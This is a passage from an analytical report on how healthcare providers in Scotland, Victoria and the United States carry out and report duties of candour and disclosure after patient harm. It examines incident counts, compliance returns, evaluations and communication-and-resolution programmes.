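NHS Forth Valley labels its seven cases as incidents that occurred in 2024/25, but most of them probably date from the previous year. It had completed only one serious review from 2024/25, which met the trigger. Six reviews left over from the year before also met it, which would account for the total of seven. The board had yet to decide whether the other 17 serious reviews from 2024/25 met the trigger.

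Ayrshire & Arran counts incidents by the date of the event and corrects the figure later. In June 2025 it reported 93 incidents for the year. By its addendum of January 2026 the number had risen to 124, and 23 more events were still waiting for a decision. The count of deaths rose from 8 to 15, perhaps because reviews of deaths take longer. The first report therefore left out at least a quarter of the year's incidents and almost half of the deaths.

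### What a low number can mean

Ayrshire & Arran's rate is about 14 times Forth Valley's. The safety of care is very unlikely to differ that much between the two regions, and the boards' own figures suggest that they classify incidents differently.

Staff in Forth Valley logged 15,251 adverse events of all kinds in 2024/25, against 9,633 in Ayrshire & Arran, which is nearly twice as many per head of population. A general reluctance to report is therefore a poor explanation for Forth Valley's low count. The difference arises later, when managers choose which events to examine for the duty and how to examine them. Forth Valley escalated 253 events to the group that commissions significant adverse event reviews, its most thorough type of review. The group commissioned reviews of 18 and turned down the other 235.

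All seven of Forth Valley's confirmed cases appear to come from these thorough reviews. In Ayrshire & Arran, only 23 of the 124 did, and the other 101 came from smaller reviews led by local managers. If we count only cases from the thorough reviews, Ayrshire & Arran's rate falls to 6.1 per 100,000, less than three times Forth Valley's. Forth Valley's undecided cases could narrow the gap further.

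Ayrshire & Arran's rate also depends on how it classifies pressure ulcers, which are wounds that develop when a patient lies or sits too long in one position. They make up 53% of its incidents, and the board has specific guidance on applying the duty to the serious ones. Without pressure ulcers, its rate would be about 15 per 100,000, close to Highland's. Another board with the same patients and the same ulcers could attribute most of them to frailty and report about half as many incidents.

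Severity filters have a similar effect. NHS Lothian considers the duty for every event in which the patient suffered moderate or major harm or died. The statutory list is wider because it includes any increase in treatment. NHS Grampian told The Press and Journal that its system rated 20 of its 60 cases as minor. If the two boards grade harm in the same way, Lothian's filter might have missed those 20 cases.

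#### When nobody checks

In Glasgow, the count is low partly because social work services had no process for deciding whether the duty applied to an incident. Glasgow City Health and Social Care Partnership runs the city's community health and social work services, with around 12,000 staff. Its chief social work officer reported the gap to the partnership's audit committee in October 2025, when the duty had been law for more than seven years (Gaffney, 2025, *Duty of Candour*).

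The partnership identified nine cases in 2024, out of 34 serious reviews in its health services. Its social work services contributed none, because nobody was assessing them. Gaffney attached the draft annual report to her paper, and the draft does not mention the problem. Members of the public who read only the annual report would see nine cases and a "yes" to the question of whether the partnership had followed the duty. (She does add that social work reviews involve families and offer apologies anyway.)

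The partnership's earlier figures are also hard to interpret. Glasgow City HSCP's *Report on Duty of Candour 2018 to 2023* covers six years in one document and lists 64 cases, with 11 to 15 a year up to 2022 and none in 2023. The fall from 11 to zero and the later rise to nine could be chance, but a change in how people recorded cases seems more likely. Gaffney explains that the pandemic stopped the partnership from carrying out the steps it planned in 2018, and that managers returned to the subject only in August 2024.

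Low numbers can also reflect safe care. Lothian may well have fewer serious incidents per head than Highland. Its annual reports can't establish this, because they do not include the events that staff ruled out, and nobody outside the board has checked those decisions.

#### Reports of zero

Many small providers report no incidents. Sciensus, a private company that provides care in patients' homes, reported none for Scotland in 2024/25 in its *Annual duty of candour report*. Cunningham's *Duty of Candour Report* lists none for Kelty Medical Practice in Fife, and seven GP practices in Forth Valley also reported none to their board. Change Grow Live's *Duty of Candour Report* (2026) lists none for its Edinburgh services in 2025/26.

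We should usually expect a provider of this size to report zero. If a GP practice has one eligible event every five years on average, and always recognises it, the practice will still report zero in about 82% of years. Seven such practices will all report zero in roughly one year out of four. A single zero is therefore almost no evidence of whether a practice is careful, lucky or not looking for events. Finding out would take several years of reports from many practices.

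A report of zero incidents deserves more suspicion when it comes from a large organisation. South Lanarkshire Council reports that no incident required the procedure in the past year, but its care services look after far more people than one surgery does, so someone should at least ask how the council checked.

A zero return is still better than no return, since it gives the provider a reason each year to consider whether it has anything to report. Some providers may not take this seriously, however. RMR's *Duty of Candour Annual Report* still has "April XX" in the heading where the provider should have filled in the dates.

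### How far providers followed the procedure

Section 24 leaves providers to assess themselves, and they do so in very different detail.

| Provider and period | Cases assessed | Provider's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Ayrshire & Arran, 2024/25 | 68 concluded, out of 124 | 65 patients or families told, with a verbal apology; 64 followed up in writing; 50 given the review report |
| NHS Highland, 2024/25 | 42 | 20 with a record of telling the patient or family; 36 written apologies; 3 reviews finished within three months |
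| NHS Lothian, 2024/25 | 33 | All steps followed in 27 |
| NHS Forth Valley, 2024/25 | 7 | Procedure followed; no breakdown |
| NHS 24, 2020/21 | 7 | Procedure followed in 6 |
| Glasgow City HSCP, 2018 to 2023 | 64 | "Yes" for every year with cases; no apology in 7 cases |

These figures are not comparable, even where they look alike, because organisations differ in how they record cases where they could not reach a family. If staff try repeatedly and fail, Ayrshire & Arran counts the case as non-compliant, while Highland counts it as compliant. The Glasgow partnership failed to reach the families of seven people who had died, and recorded that it had followed the duty. NHS 24 could not identify one patient's next of kin, and recorded that it had not followed the duty.

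Ayrshire & Arran's lowest figure also understates its compliance, because the Regulations require only that the board offer the review report. Of the 18 patients or families who did not receive the report, 11 had declined it and five never replied to the offer. The board therefore met the requirement in at least 66 of 68 cases. In one of the remaining two, it could not reach the family, and in the other, the reviewers gave no reason for not sharing the report.

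NHS Lothian is less precise but explains why six of its cases were incomplete. In some, staff told people about the review without offering a meeting, and in some there was no evidence of an initial apology. In others, the hospital had already dealt with the matter as a complaint and thought it wrong to contact the family again.

Highland's results are the worst in the table, but it also published the most about its failings. It recorded the date of first contact in only 13 cases, and it missed the guidance's ten-day target in all 13. It offered a meeting before the review in 10 cases and only after the review in 25. In the other seven, it either made no offer or has no record of one. It did not record when the procedure started, so it measured the three-month limit for reviews from the date of the incident, which is stricter than the law requires. Part of the problem is therefore poor record-keeping.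 The board also points out that its patient safety team has barely grown since the Act took effect, while its work has increased.

Delays also occur outside Highland. *Duty of Candour events*, from NHS Golden Jubilee, a special board that runs a national hospital, covers four incidents in one year. The reviews of two were still open, and the board expected both to overrun.

Forth Valley's one-line assurance looks better than Highland's list of missed steps, but perhaps only because Forth Valley checked or published less. Jamieson had praised boards that explained how far they had followed the procedure instead of answering yes or no. The law doesn't reward either approach, and Highland's would give newspapers more to report.

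Highland's most serious admission is that its written apology is often the first contact it makes with the patient or family under the procedure. In some cases the apology came more than a year after the incident. Ward staff may have spoken to them at the time, since the board's figures leave out conversations that staff noted only in the clinical records. If staff didn't, the patient or family would have learned from the letter that something had gone wrong.

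## Victoria's compliance returns and measured results

Victorian services report to Safer Care Victoria, which can compare them, but the public sees little more than a few statewide percentages. In Scotland, every provider publishes its own account, but nobody combines these accounts.

### What services report and what the public sees

Health services have had to report their compliance with the duty since July 2023, seven months after it took effect. Safer Care Victoria uses these returns to monitor how far services have adopted the practices the law requires, according to its *Sentinel events Annual report 2023–24* (2025). The report doesn't list what services must enter. The only published figure that seems to come from the returns is the share of patients and families who opted out of the process. The report has no count of SAPSEs, the events that trigger the duty, and no figure for how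 many patients received an apology within 24 hours or a meeting within ten business days.

The other disclosure figures come from an older scheme, under which hospitals notify the agency of sentinel events. The agency records whether open disclosure had begun when the hospital reported the event and whether it was complete six months later. Because this scheme predates the duty, disclosure can be compared before and after the duty began. But the scheme covers only the worst cases. The man with the missed wrist fracture would be owed candour under the Act, but his case probably wouldn't be a sentinel event, so no published figure would show whether anyone had told him.

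The agency publishes all of these indicators only for the state as a whole, so patients can't look up their own hospital. Mental health is the only field it reports separately. In 2023–24, hospitals had begun disclosure by the time of notification in 97% of mental health events, compared with 85% of all events.

There is a reasonable case for withholding each hospital's figures. The agency treats frequent notification as a sign of a healthy safety culture, and a hospital that expects a bad headline has a motive to notify less. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether a statewide 70% comes from most hospitals complying fairly well or from some complying fully and others very little.

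The agency also publishes the figures late. Its *Sentinel events annual report 2022–2023* (2024) is dated August 2024, more than a year after the period it covers, and the next one is dated April 2025. At that pace the report for 2024–25 would have appeared in the first half of 2026, but there is no sign of it. The agency's corporate report for that year, Safer Care Victoria's *Annual report 2024–25* (2025), doesn't fill the gap, because its page of the year's numbers includes nothing on candour. The public series therefore stops in June 2024, 19 months after the duty began.

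### The power to name a service

The strongest sanction in the Victorian scheme is the minister's power to name a service publicly after two or more serious failures.

There is no sign that any minister has used the naming power. The agency's annual report describes its interventions in 2024–25, including four targeted reviews of complex safety problems and the tracking of recommendations from ten reviews at 13 services. It doesn't connect any of these with candour, and it doesn't list a naming. A minister would probably announce a naming directly, so its absence from the report is only modest evidence that nobody has used the power.

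The threshold may explain the lack of cases. A missed deadline counts only as minor, so a hospital could be late with every review for years and still not qualify for naming. Hospitals often miss deadlines. In 2023–24 they took 76 business days on average to review a sentinel event in a single service, against a limit of 50. Reviews that involved several services averaged 93 days, against a limit of 75. About a third of all reviews took 80 days or more, which exceeds both limits.

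Serious failures, such as never telling the family, are harder for the agency to discover, because it relies mainly on what the service reports about itself. Suppose two hospitals each injure a patient badly and tell neither family. One hospital confirmed a SAPSE and then let the case drift, so it has a record of a duty it didn't carry out. The other decided that the harm was a known complication, so its returns show nothing wrong. The naming power threatens only the hospital that recognised the event. (The agency could audit the other hospital's rejected cases, but no results of such an audit seem to be public.)

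The power might still work as a threat. A hospital board may take candour more seriously because a minister could name the hospital, even if no minister ever has. Nobody has measured whether boards think this way.

### Disclosure after sentinel events

Victoria counts these events by financial year, from July to June. The duty began on 30 November 2022, five months into the 2022–23 year, so 2021–22 was the last full year without the duty and 2023–24 was the first full year with it.

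The table gives the published percentages. Each count in brackets is the percentage multiplied by the number of events that hospitals notified, assuming the percentage covers all of those events.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel events notified | 240 | 245 | 193 |
| Disclosure begun at notification | 83% (199) | 79% (194) | 85% (164) |
| Disclosure completed at six months | 35% (84) | 58% (142) | 70% (135) |
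| Full report given to the patient or family at six months | 9% (22) | 46% (113) | 68% (131) |
| Patient or family satisfied with the outcome of the review | 93% | 91% | 88% |

The biggest change is in how many people receive the report. Before the duty, fewer than one in ten had it after six months. Two years later, about two in three did. The Act is a plausible cause because it made a written report to the patient compulsory. It also kept reviews out of court, which removed one reason for hospitals to withhold them. Both changes came in together, so the series can't show how much each contributed.

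The share of completed disclosures doubled over the same period, but this partly counts the same improvement twice. In 2021–22, hospitals described disclosure as complete in 35% of cases although only 9% of families had the full report, so hospitals must often have counted a conversation as enough. By 2023–24 the two figures were almost equal, and hospitals may now wait until the family has the report before they call disclosure complete. If so, they are applying a stricter standard than before, and the true improvement is larger than it looks.

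The start of disclosure improved much less. The share of events in which hospitals had begun disclosure by the time they notified rose from 83% to 85%, with a dip in the year the duty began. This measure is also weaker than it sounds, because hospitals often notify late. They must notify a sentinel event within three business days of becoming aware of it, but in 2023–24 they did so for only 17% of events and took 22 business days on average. Late notification gives hospitals more time to speak to the family first, yet they still hadn't begun disclosure in 15% of cases.

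Satisfaction fell from 93% to 88%, but this may not be bad news. The agency doesn't say how many people answered or who asked them. If hospitals asked only people who had received the full report, about 20 people were satisfied in 2021–22 and about 115 in 2023–24. The 93% would then come from a small group whose hospitals chose to share the report when few others did, and their cases probably went best.

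#### What else could explain the rise

Safer Care Victoria attributes the improvement to hospitals making the duty part of their practice, but it has no comparison group, such as hospitals not covered by the duty whose patients suffered similar harm over the same years. Reviews were also improving in other ways. The share of review teams with a consumer representative (a member of the public who speaks for patients) rose from 70% to 95% in two years. The agency had been pressing hospitals for better reviews, and that pressure might have produced some of the increase in disclosure even without a new law.

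A longer series, which the agency prints in its chapter on mental health, adds two earlier years for the state as a whole.

| | 2019–20 | 2020–21 | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel events notified | 186 | 168 | 240 | 245 | 193 |
| Disclosure begun at notification | 89% | 91% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Patient or family contributed to the review | 35% | 45% | 47% | 59% | 61% |

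Hospitals were more likely to have begun disclosure by the time of notification in 2019–20 and 2020–21, before the duty existed, than in 2023–24. The share rose from 79% to 85% over the last two years, but this recovered only half of the fall since 2020–21.

The share of reviews that families contributed to rose by 14 percentage points in the two years after the duty, but it had already risen by 12 in the two years before. The measure may also overstate contributions, because the agency describes the 118 cases behind the latest figure of 61% as those where the family contributed or had the opportunity to. A family that declined the invitation could be counted as having contributed.

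Finally, hospitals supply the data themselves. The agency checks whether each review meets its standards, but it doesn't describe any routine check with patients to confirm that the hospital made the disclosures it reported.

### Fewer events, higher percentages

Hospitals notified 52 fewer sentinel events in 2023–24 than in the year before, a fall of 21%. A hospital that doesn't notify an event is probably also less open with the family. If such events are missing from the statistics, the disclosure percentages rise even though patients are no better informed.

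The counts in the first table show how large the effect could be. The share of completed disclosures rose from 58% to 70% between 2022–23 and 2023–24, but the number fell from about 142 to about 135. In the worst case, hospitals failed to notify 52 events in 2023–24 and completed disclosure in none of them, which would make the true rate 135 out of 245, or 55%, slightly lower than the year before. On the same assumption, 53% of families would have received the full report, still above the previous year's 46%. Both rates would remain far above those of 2021–22. The fall in notifications could therefore account for the latest rise in completed disclosures, but not for the whole improvement since the duty began.

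The five-year series gives another reason to suspect this effect. The fewer events hospitals notified in a year, the larger the share in which they had begun disclosure. This holds across all five years, from 91% of 168 events to 79% of 245. Five years is very little data, but we would expect this pattern if the events hospitals notify in some years but not others are the ones they handle less openly.

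Part of the decrease has an innocent explanation. The agency had put the notification of falls on hold until February 2024, and its percentages imply about 14 fewer falls and 17 fewer healthcare-associated infections than in 2022–23. The drop in infections may be a real decline. Together, the two categories would account for about 31 of the overall decrease of 52.

The rest of the fall looks more like a change in reporting. The agency says that changes in the amount and complexity of care don't seem to explain the fall on their own. Three services notified less than half as many events as the year before. Of the 77 public services, the number that notified any event has dropped each year, from 44 to 39 to 32. Private hospitals notified more events, up from 24 to 33, after the agency and the health department helped more of them use the reporting portal.

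The 96 day procedure centres, where patients have minor operations and go home the same day, notified nothing in any of the three years. This would mean nothing for a single small centre, as with the Scottish GP practices that report zero, but together the centres operated for 288 years without notifying a sentinel event. If each centre had one such event every 20 years on average and notified it, we would expect about 14 notifications, and the chance of none would be less than one in a million. Their care may be that safe, since they choose healthy patients and simple procedures. Some patients may also deteriorate at home and go to a hospital, where staff treat the complication without telling the centre. The agency seems to have this in mind when it asks services how they tell each other about harm they discover.

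### Who opts out

During 2023–24, the share of patients and families who opted out within six months fell each quarter, from 31% to 26%, 22% and then 21%. The agency finds this reassuring and interprets it as a sign of better engagement.

That may be right, but other explanations fit. Hospitals new to the signature rule might at first have counted people who only said no by phone. The rate would then have fallen as hospitals learned the rule, even if patients felt the same as before. The drop could also be due to chance. The agency doesn't say whether the percentages refer to sentinel events or to all SAPSEs. If they cover only sentinel events, there were about 48 in an average quarter, and the drop from 31% to 21% amounts to five people.

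Even at the lowest figure, one in five people declined a process designed for their benefit, and nothing published shows why. Some families may find the meetings too painful, distrust the hospital or feel they already know enough. A hospital could also make opting out sound like the easy choice, and requiring a signature does not prevent that.

Opt-outs could explain most of the shortfall in the disclosure rates. On average, about 25 in every 100 patients opted out during the year, and 68 in every 100 received the full report. If both figures describe the same patients, and nobody who opted out received a report, hospitals would have given the full report to roughly nine in ten of the 75 who still wanted it. The calculation doesn't work if the opt-out figures cover all SAPSEs. The agency could settle this by publishing the numbers behind its percentages.

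### Severe events that hospitals did not notify

These rates exclude events that hospitals failed to notify, and there were probably many. The best evidence comes from 2019–20, three years before the duty began. Public hospital staff gave 859 incidents the most severe rating that year, according to the nurses' and midwives' union (ANMF), which cited the agency's review. Public hospitals notified 166 sentinel events, equal to 19% of that number.

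This only approximates a recognition rate, because staff rate an incident's severity by the harm, whereas a sentinel event must also result from some deficiency in the system or process of care. An unavoidable death might get the top rating without being a sentinel event. But the agency thought many of the events hospitals had not notified were likely to meet the criteria. If only half of the 859 did, hospitals notified about 39% of them. AusDoc's *Maternity errors top sentinel events list*, an article on the same year from a news site for doctors, also reports that the agency called sentinel events significantly under-reported.

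Because of this gap, the disclosure percentages for that year describe only a minority of the most severe incidents. The 693 families may still have been told what happened, since a hospital can tell a family everything without notifying the agency. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for any year since the duty began. It would be the most useful single figure, because it could show whether the law has changed how many serious events hospitals recognise.

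More recent evidence is anecdotal. Safer Care Victoria says it receives about six complaints a year through the health minister's office about what turn out to be sentinel events. In those cases the patient or family had to write to a politician before the hospital classified the event correctly. AMA Victoria, the state branch of the doctors' association, cites a Herald Sun claim that hospitals fail to report potentially preventable child deaths consistently, and blames differences between the state and national definitions. The state definition leaves a lot to judgement, because 169 of the 193 events in 2023–24 fell into a Victoria-only category for any other event that causes death or serious harm.

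### What staff reported

The Victorian Government commissioned an evaluation of the duty from a team of researchers, clinicians and patients' representatives led from Macquarie University in Sydney. The team was not wholly independent, because it worked in partnership with Safer Care Victoria, which oversees the duty, and included people from the agency. The team's systematic review had found no proper evaluation of a candour law anywhere, so it had little earlier work to build on.

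*Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia* (Harrison, Adams and colleagues, 2025) covers the part of the evaluation about staff. The researchers surveyed 170 people who had worked in Victorian health services since the duty began, fewer than the 300 they had hoped for, and interviewed 25 of them. Respondents chose to take part after seeing the survey through Safer Care Victoria, professional bodies or social media, and 47% were managers, including quality and risk managers.

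| Statement | Share of respondents who agreed |
|---|---|
| Leaders are aware of the duty | 87% |
| My organisation follows the requirements when a SAPSE occurs | 78% |
| The duty is correctly complied with in practice | 66% |
| Leaders have made sure staff have the skills and knowledge | 55% |
| My own response to a SAPSE has changed | 53% |
| Accountability to patients and families has increased | 53% |
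| The management of incidents has improved | 39% |
| Incident reporting has improved | 38% |

Although the two statements are similar, 78% of respondents agreed with one and 66% with the other. Some evidently think their organisation follows the duty but doesn't get it quite right. Managers were more likely than others to agree with the statements, and they made up nearly half of the sample but a much smaller part of the workforce, so a representative survey would probably have given lower figures.

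Only 50 people thought that incident reporting had improved, and the rest were neutral or disagreed. These answers bear most directly on whether the duty brings more harm to light. Together with the fall in notifications, they suggest that the duty has mainly changed what hospitals do after they recognise an event.

In their comments, respondents also mostly described benefits that arise after that point. Of the 102 who commented, 36 mentioned honesty and trust with families, and 21 mentioned that families now take more part in reviews. Harrison and colleagues conclude that the duty has made the handling of serious events more structured and consistent. Staff complained about rigid timeframes and heavy documentation, which they felt made it harder to respond to each family's needs.

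Two of the seven themes the researchers drew from the interviews were that services identify and review events inconsistently and that the threshold for the duty is open to interpretation. Staff also asked for ways to apply the definition of a SAPSE more consistently. Services can be inconsistent without bad faith, as with the surgeon who honestly thinks the fracture would have shifted anyway. But confirming a SAPSE commits a busy unit to the whole procedure and its deadlines, so staff always have a reason to decide that a doubtful event doesn't qualify. Interviews can show that these decisions vary, but only an outsider with access to the rejected cases could measure how often a service avoids the duty.

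#### Western Health's own evaluation

Western Health, the Melbourne network with the "SAPSE huddle", evaluated its own process a year after the duty began and shared the results through Safer Care Victoria. The network gives every patient or family a named contact, who contacts them fortnightly during the review and handles the meeting paperwork.

Nine patients agreed to an interview. All nine found the written information helpful and seven were satisfied with the support, but only four found the process beneficial. Others said that it hadn't changed the outcome, that the hospital's account conflicted with their own, that contact came at the wrong time, or that the report was late. The interviewer was the named contact who had looked after families during the process. Most people would hesitate to tell that person the process hadn't helped, so four out of nine may be an overestimate.

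The network also surveyed staff, and 66 replied. Of these, 89% had heard of the law, 56% had completed the training and only 44% felt confident that they understood the process. Nearly half were managers, so confidence on the wards may well be lower. Western Health has since added training and time away from clinical work for reviews. It now pays for taxis and parking when patients come to candour meetings. It has also set up a faster, free route for families' freedom-of-information requests, which should help those who want documents beyond the report.

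### What patients reported

Adams, Bowditch and colleagues published the evaluation's study of patients, *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour*, on 31 August 2026. They surveyed 72 people and interviewed 13, five of whom had also done the survey. They recruited participants between February and August 2025 through patient networks, Safer Care Victoria's registers of consumer representatives, universities and LinkedIn.

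Most respondents (61%) had never heard of the duty, but once they knew what it was, 78% thought it useful. People in these networks take more interest in health policy than most, so awareness among ordinary patients is probably lower still. Low awareness weakens any part of the scheme that relies on patients to complain when a hospital doesn't follow the procedure.

Thirty-four respondents said that they had experienced an adverse event, and their accounts are much worse than the official figures.

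| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who first identified the incident? | The respondent, 21 of 34 |
| Were staff open about it? | No, 17 of 34; yes, 11; not sure, 6 |
| Was there a meeting afterwards? | No, 18 of 33; yes, 15 |
| Were you satisfied with how promptly staff communicated? | Yes, 7 of 20 |
| Were you satisfied with the meeting? | Yes, 8 of 31; no, 17; unsure, 6 |

The results on satisfaction with the meeting look worse than they should, because 31 people answered the question but only 15 had reported having a meeting. About half the answers must therefore have come from people who never had one. If all eight satisfied respondents were among the 15, just over half of those who had a meeting were satisfied with it.

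We also can't read the table as a rate of compliance with the law, because many of these events probably didn't trigger the duty. The duty generally starts at moderate harm, but nine respondents said they had suffered no harm and seven said minor harm. The tables don't show which of these people had a meeting. If none of the 16 had one, then only two of the 18 people with major or severe harm went without a meeting, and the hospitals mostly did what the law requires. But if the 18 people without a meeting were the same 18 who had major or severe harm, the hospitals failed all of them.

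Self-selection makes the results more uncertain. People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about hospital errors than people whose hospital treated them well, and 34 is a small number. The study was also open to anyone who had received care since the duty began, so some of the events participants described may predate it.

The finding that 21 people identified the incident themselves is harder to dismiss, even in a sample like this one. It doesn't necessarily mean that staff concealed anything, since someone who wakes in agony after an operation may know that something is wrong before the nurse does. But if patients often notice harm first, whether the duty starts depends on staff listening to them and logging what they say. Hospitals could count how many of their confirmed SAPSEs were first reported by a patient or relative. A very low number would be a warning sign that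 they were missing such reports.

Several people told Adams and colleagues that they distrusted letting the hospital decide whether the harm was serious enough to trigger the duty. One pointed out that clinicians may class an injury as less than moderate when the patient and family don't, especially if the damage is psychological. The law covers lasting psychological harm, but respondents felt that hospitals overlook it. Others doubted that a compulsory apology could be sincere. One wrote, "The process is for the service, not for the family/consumer."

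## Voluntary disclosure programmes and state mandates in the United States

The United States has no national duty of candour. Since 2001 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, has required them to tell patients about the outcomes of their care, including unanticipated ones (*The power and pain of words*, 2025). Nobody seems to publish how often hospitals do this. Some hospitals go further and run communication-and-resolution programmes, in which they tell the patient about the harm, investigate it, and offer compensation if their care was to blame. Hospitals adopt these programmes voluntarily, often hoping to spend less on malpractice claims.

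### How a programme handles an injury

A case usually starts with an incident report from staff, but it can also start when a patient gives notice of a lawsuit. The hospital's risk managers, who deal with injuries and claims, check the case against an entry threshold. In CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution), a Massachusetts programme, a case qualifies if the patient suffered permanent harm, or temporary harm that led to a longer hospital stay, an invasive procedure or at least three outpatient visits. This description comes from *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology does not lead*, Stanford's account of a 2017 study. The man with the missed wrist fracture would qualify because he needed an operation. Nobody would first have to decide whether the missed X-ray made the operation necessary, whereas in Scotland that opinion determines whether the procedure starts.

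Staff then tell the patient what they know and say they are sorry it happened. Next, the hospital investigates, and reviewers have to determine whether the care met the accepted standard and whether any lapse caused the harm. According to *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (2025), reviewers should assess the care honestly and not ask how well the hospital could defend it in court.

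If substandard care caused the harm, the patient receives an apology and an offer of fair compensation. If the care was reasonable, the patient still receives an honest explanation and sympathy, and sometimes the hospital waives a bill. In both cases the hospital should support the staff involved and use what it learned to make care safer. If a surgeon honestly thinks the fracture would have shifted anyway, the man could lose his compensation, but he would still hear about the first X-ray.

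Alan Woodward, a co-founder of the alliance behind CARe, said the process takes six months or less, while a lawsuit can take up to five years (*Candor laws growing, but are they effective?*, The Hospitalist, 2016).

### Why a hospital that pays its own claims might gain

Many large teaching hospitals insure themselves, paying legal fees and compensation from their own fund. If a patient decides not to sue, the hospital keeps the money it would have spent.

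Some people sue mainly to find out what happened, so disclosure could prevent their lawsuits. In a project funded by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), researchers in Texas interviewed 72 patients and relatives who had experienced medical harm. Most had no intention of suing, but some felt that a lawsuit was the only reliable way to get information. An explanation can also dissuade people from bringing a weak case. A hospital that gave good care would probably win in court, but it would still have to pay its lawyers.

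Suppose 100 patients a year suffer serious harm at a self-insured hospital, and 12 of them bring claims. The hospital spends $100,000 defending each claim and pays $200,000 in each of the four it loses, so its bill is $2 million. It then starts a programme, admits fault in nine cases and pays each of those patients $75,000. Five other patients bring claims, and the hospital loses two. Its bill falls to about $1.6 million, even though 11 patients now receive money instead of four. But if ten other patients had brought claims instead of five, and the hospital had still lost two, its bill would have risen to almost $2.1 million. On these invented figures, the programme saves money only if it prevents many lawsuits.

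The financial incentive to disclose is strongest with patients who would have asked questions anyway and weakest with those who suspect nothing. If the hospital never tells the man with the broken wrist about the June X-ray, he will probably never bring a claim, and telling him creates the risk of one. With patients like him, the hospital's reason to disclose has to be principle, or fear that they will find out later.

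The incentive also weakens if several insurers are involved. At many community hospitals, the surgeon is not an employee and has a separate insurer. If the hospital discloses the surgeon's error, the surgeon's insurer may have to pay, so that insurer has reason to prefer silence. AHRQ's evaluation of the projects it funded therefore leaves open whether a model developed at self-insured teaching hospitals will work in community hospitals. A more basic problem for doctors in small practices is that they have no in-house lawyer to run the process, as one Iowa obstetrician told The Hospitalist.

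### From Michigan to Massachusetts

In the late 1990s some American hospitals began "disclosure and apology" programmes. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system also began offering money when an error or a system failure had harmed a patient. By the university's own figures, claims made before a lawsuit fell from 260 a year to about 100, and average legal expenses per case halved.

These figures made Michigan the model for others, but they come from a before-and-after comparison, and claims can fall for other reasons, such as changes to malpractice law. Texas changed its law in 2003. At the University of Texas hospitals, which had no working disclosure programme, the share of claims that became lawsuits fell from 54% in 2001–02 to 31% in 2009–12, and the average payment fell from $290,992 to $90,429.

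The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago started its own version, called Seven Pillars, in 2006. Its researchers compared the five years before with the seven years after. Claims, legal fees, settlements and total liability costs all fell, and the hospital's insurance fund went from a $30 million deficit to a $40 million surplus. The study had no comparison group either, but it tracked the trend over many quarters, which makes coincidence somewhat less likely.

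Illinois also has the most useful American evidence on whether staff recognise harm. Incident reports rose from 1,500 a year to 10,000, according to The Hospitalist, and AHRQ lists significant increases in root-cause reviews and in consultations about communicating with patients. Staff can't disclose harm that nobody reports, so the rise in reports could matter more to patients than a better apology. But most incident reports concern minor events, and neither source gives the number of seriously harmed patients whom staff told about the harm. The consultation figures are the closest either source comes to counting disclosures.

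The federal government then tried to spread the model. AHRQ funded seven demonstration projects on safety and liability, four of which trained staff in disclosure and aimed to run programmes loosely based on Michigan's. In 2016 it published CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution), a toolkit for hospitals setting up a programme. David Mayer of MedStar Health, a large community health system, reported in the *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that MedStar had begun introducing CANDOR across ten hospitals in April 2014.

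Massachusetts combined a programme with a law. Since 2012, patients have had to wait 182 days before filing a malpractice suit, which gives the hospital time to investigate and make an offer. The alliance of hospitals and doctors that Woodward helped found then used federal money to test CARe at six hospitals.

### The New York study

The fullest published account of what patients were told comes from a general surgery programme at five large teaching hospitals in New York City. The hospitals recorded all 125 cases in the programme over 22 months. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) reports the results, and AHRQ's evaluation covers the same cases but gives some different figures. The counts in brackets are the percentages multiplied by 125.

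| | Journal article | AHRQ |
|---|---|---|
| Staff disclosed the event | 92% (115) | 79% (99) |
| Staff explained the harm | 88% (110) | 88% (110) |
| Staff apologised | 72.8% (91) | Sympathy only, 64% (80); accepting responsibility, 13% (16) |

The two disclosure rates probably differ because the two sources defined disclosure differently. AHRQ explains that staff also talked to the patients in the other 21% of cases, but typically regarded the harm as a known complication rather than an adverse event. The journal's higher figure presumably includes many of these conversations. A patient who is told only that "this sometimes happens" may not realise that the hospital is looking into anything.

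Reviewers decided that substandard care had caused the harm in 30 cases, while staff apologised and accepted responsibility in about 16. Even if all 16 of those apologies went to patients in the first group, at least about 14 patients harmed by substandard care didn't get such an apology. The hospitals pointed out that New York law doesn't prevent an apology from being used in court.

The hospitals were also reluctant to pay. Reviewers thought compensation was appropriate in nine of the 30 cases and a waived bill in 12, but the hospitals told only six of those nine patients about the compensation. Some staff worried that talking about money would encourage claims, or that negotiating with a patient who had no lawyer would look coercive.

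Within 12 to 15 months of the end of the process, 20 of the 125 cases had led to a claim or lawsuit: 14 lawsuits and six claims without one. Eleven of the 20 involved substandard care that had caused harm, and the hospital had offered compensation in three of these. If the 11 belong to the same group of 30, then 37% of patients with a strong case took legal action, compared with 9% of the other 95. The programme therefore did worst in the cases where an early offer should have helped most. (The numbers are too small to show whether offers prevent lawsuits.)

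Staff in the operating theatre and on the wards were often slow to report. A quarter of the events reached the risk or quality department within 24 hours, half within six days, and a quarter took more than 18 days. Once staff had started talking to the patient, they finished within two days in half of the cases. In 44% of cases, hospitals found a way to improve safety. The clinicians involved knew little about how the programme worked but were satisfied with their experience.

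These percentages cover only cases that a hospital had already entered in the programme, and each hospital entered about one a month. General surgery at a large teaching hospital involves thousands of operations a year, so the hospitals very likely missed or excluded some patients with serious harm. The disclosure rate among all such patients was probably lower.

The evaluation calls its findings descriptive and preliminary. It had no comparison group or tests of statistical significance, and the hospitals were running several other safety projects at the time. The study describes well what happens inside a programme, but it can't show that the programme made staff more open.

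### Massachusetts, on claims and on disclosure

Michelle Mello of Stanford and her colleagues studied CARe at the six Massachusetts hospitals (two large medical centres and four community hospitals). Their 2017 article covers 989 events from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 929 entered the programme because someone reported an adverse event, and 60 because the hospital had received notice that the patient intended to sue.

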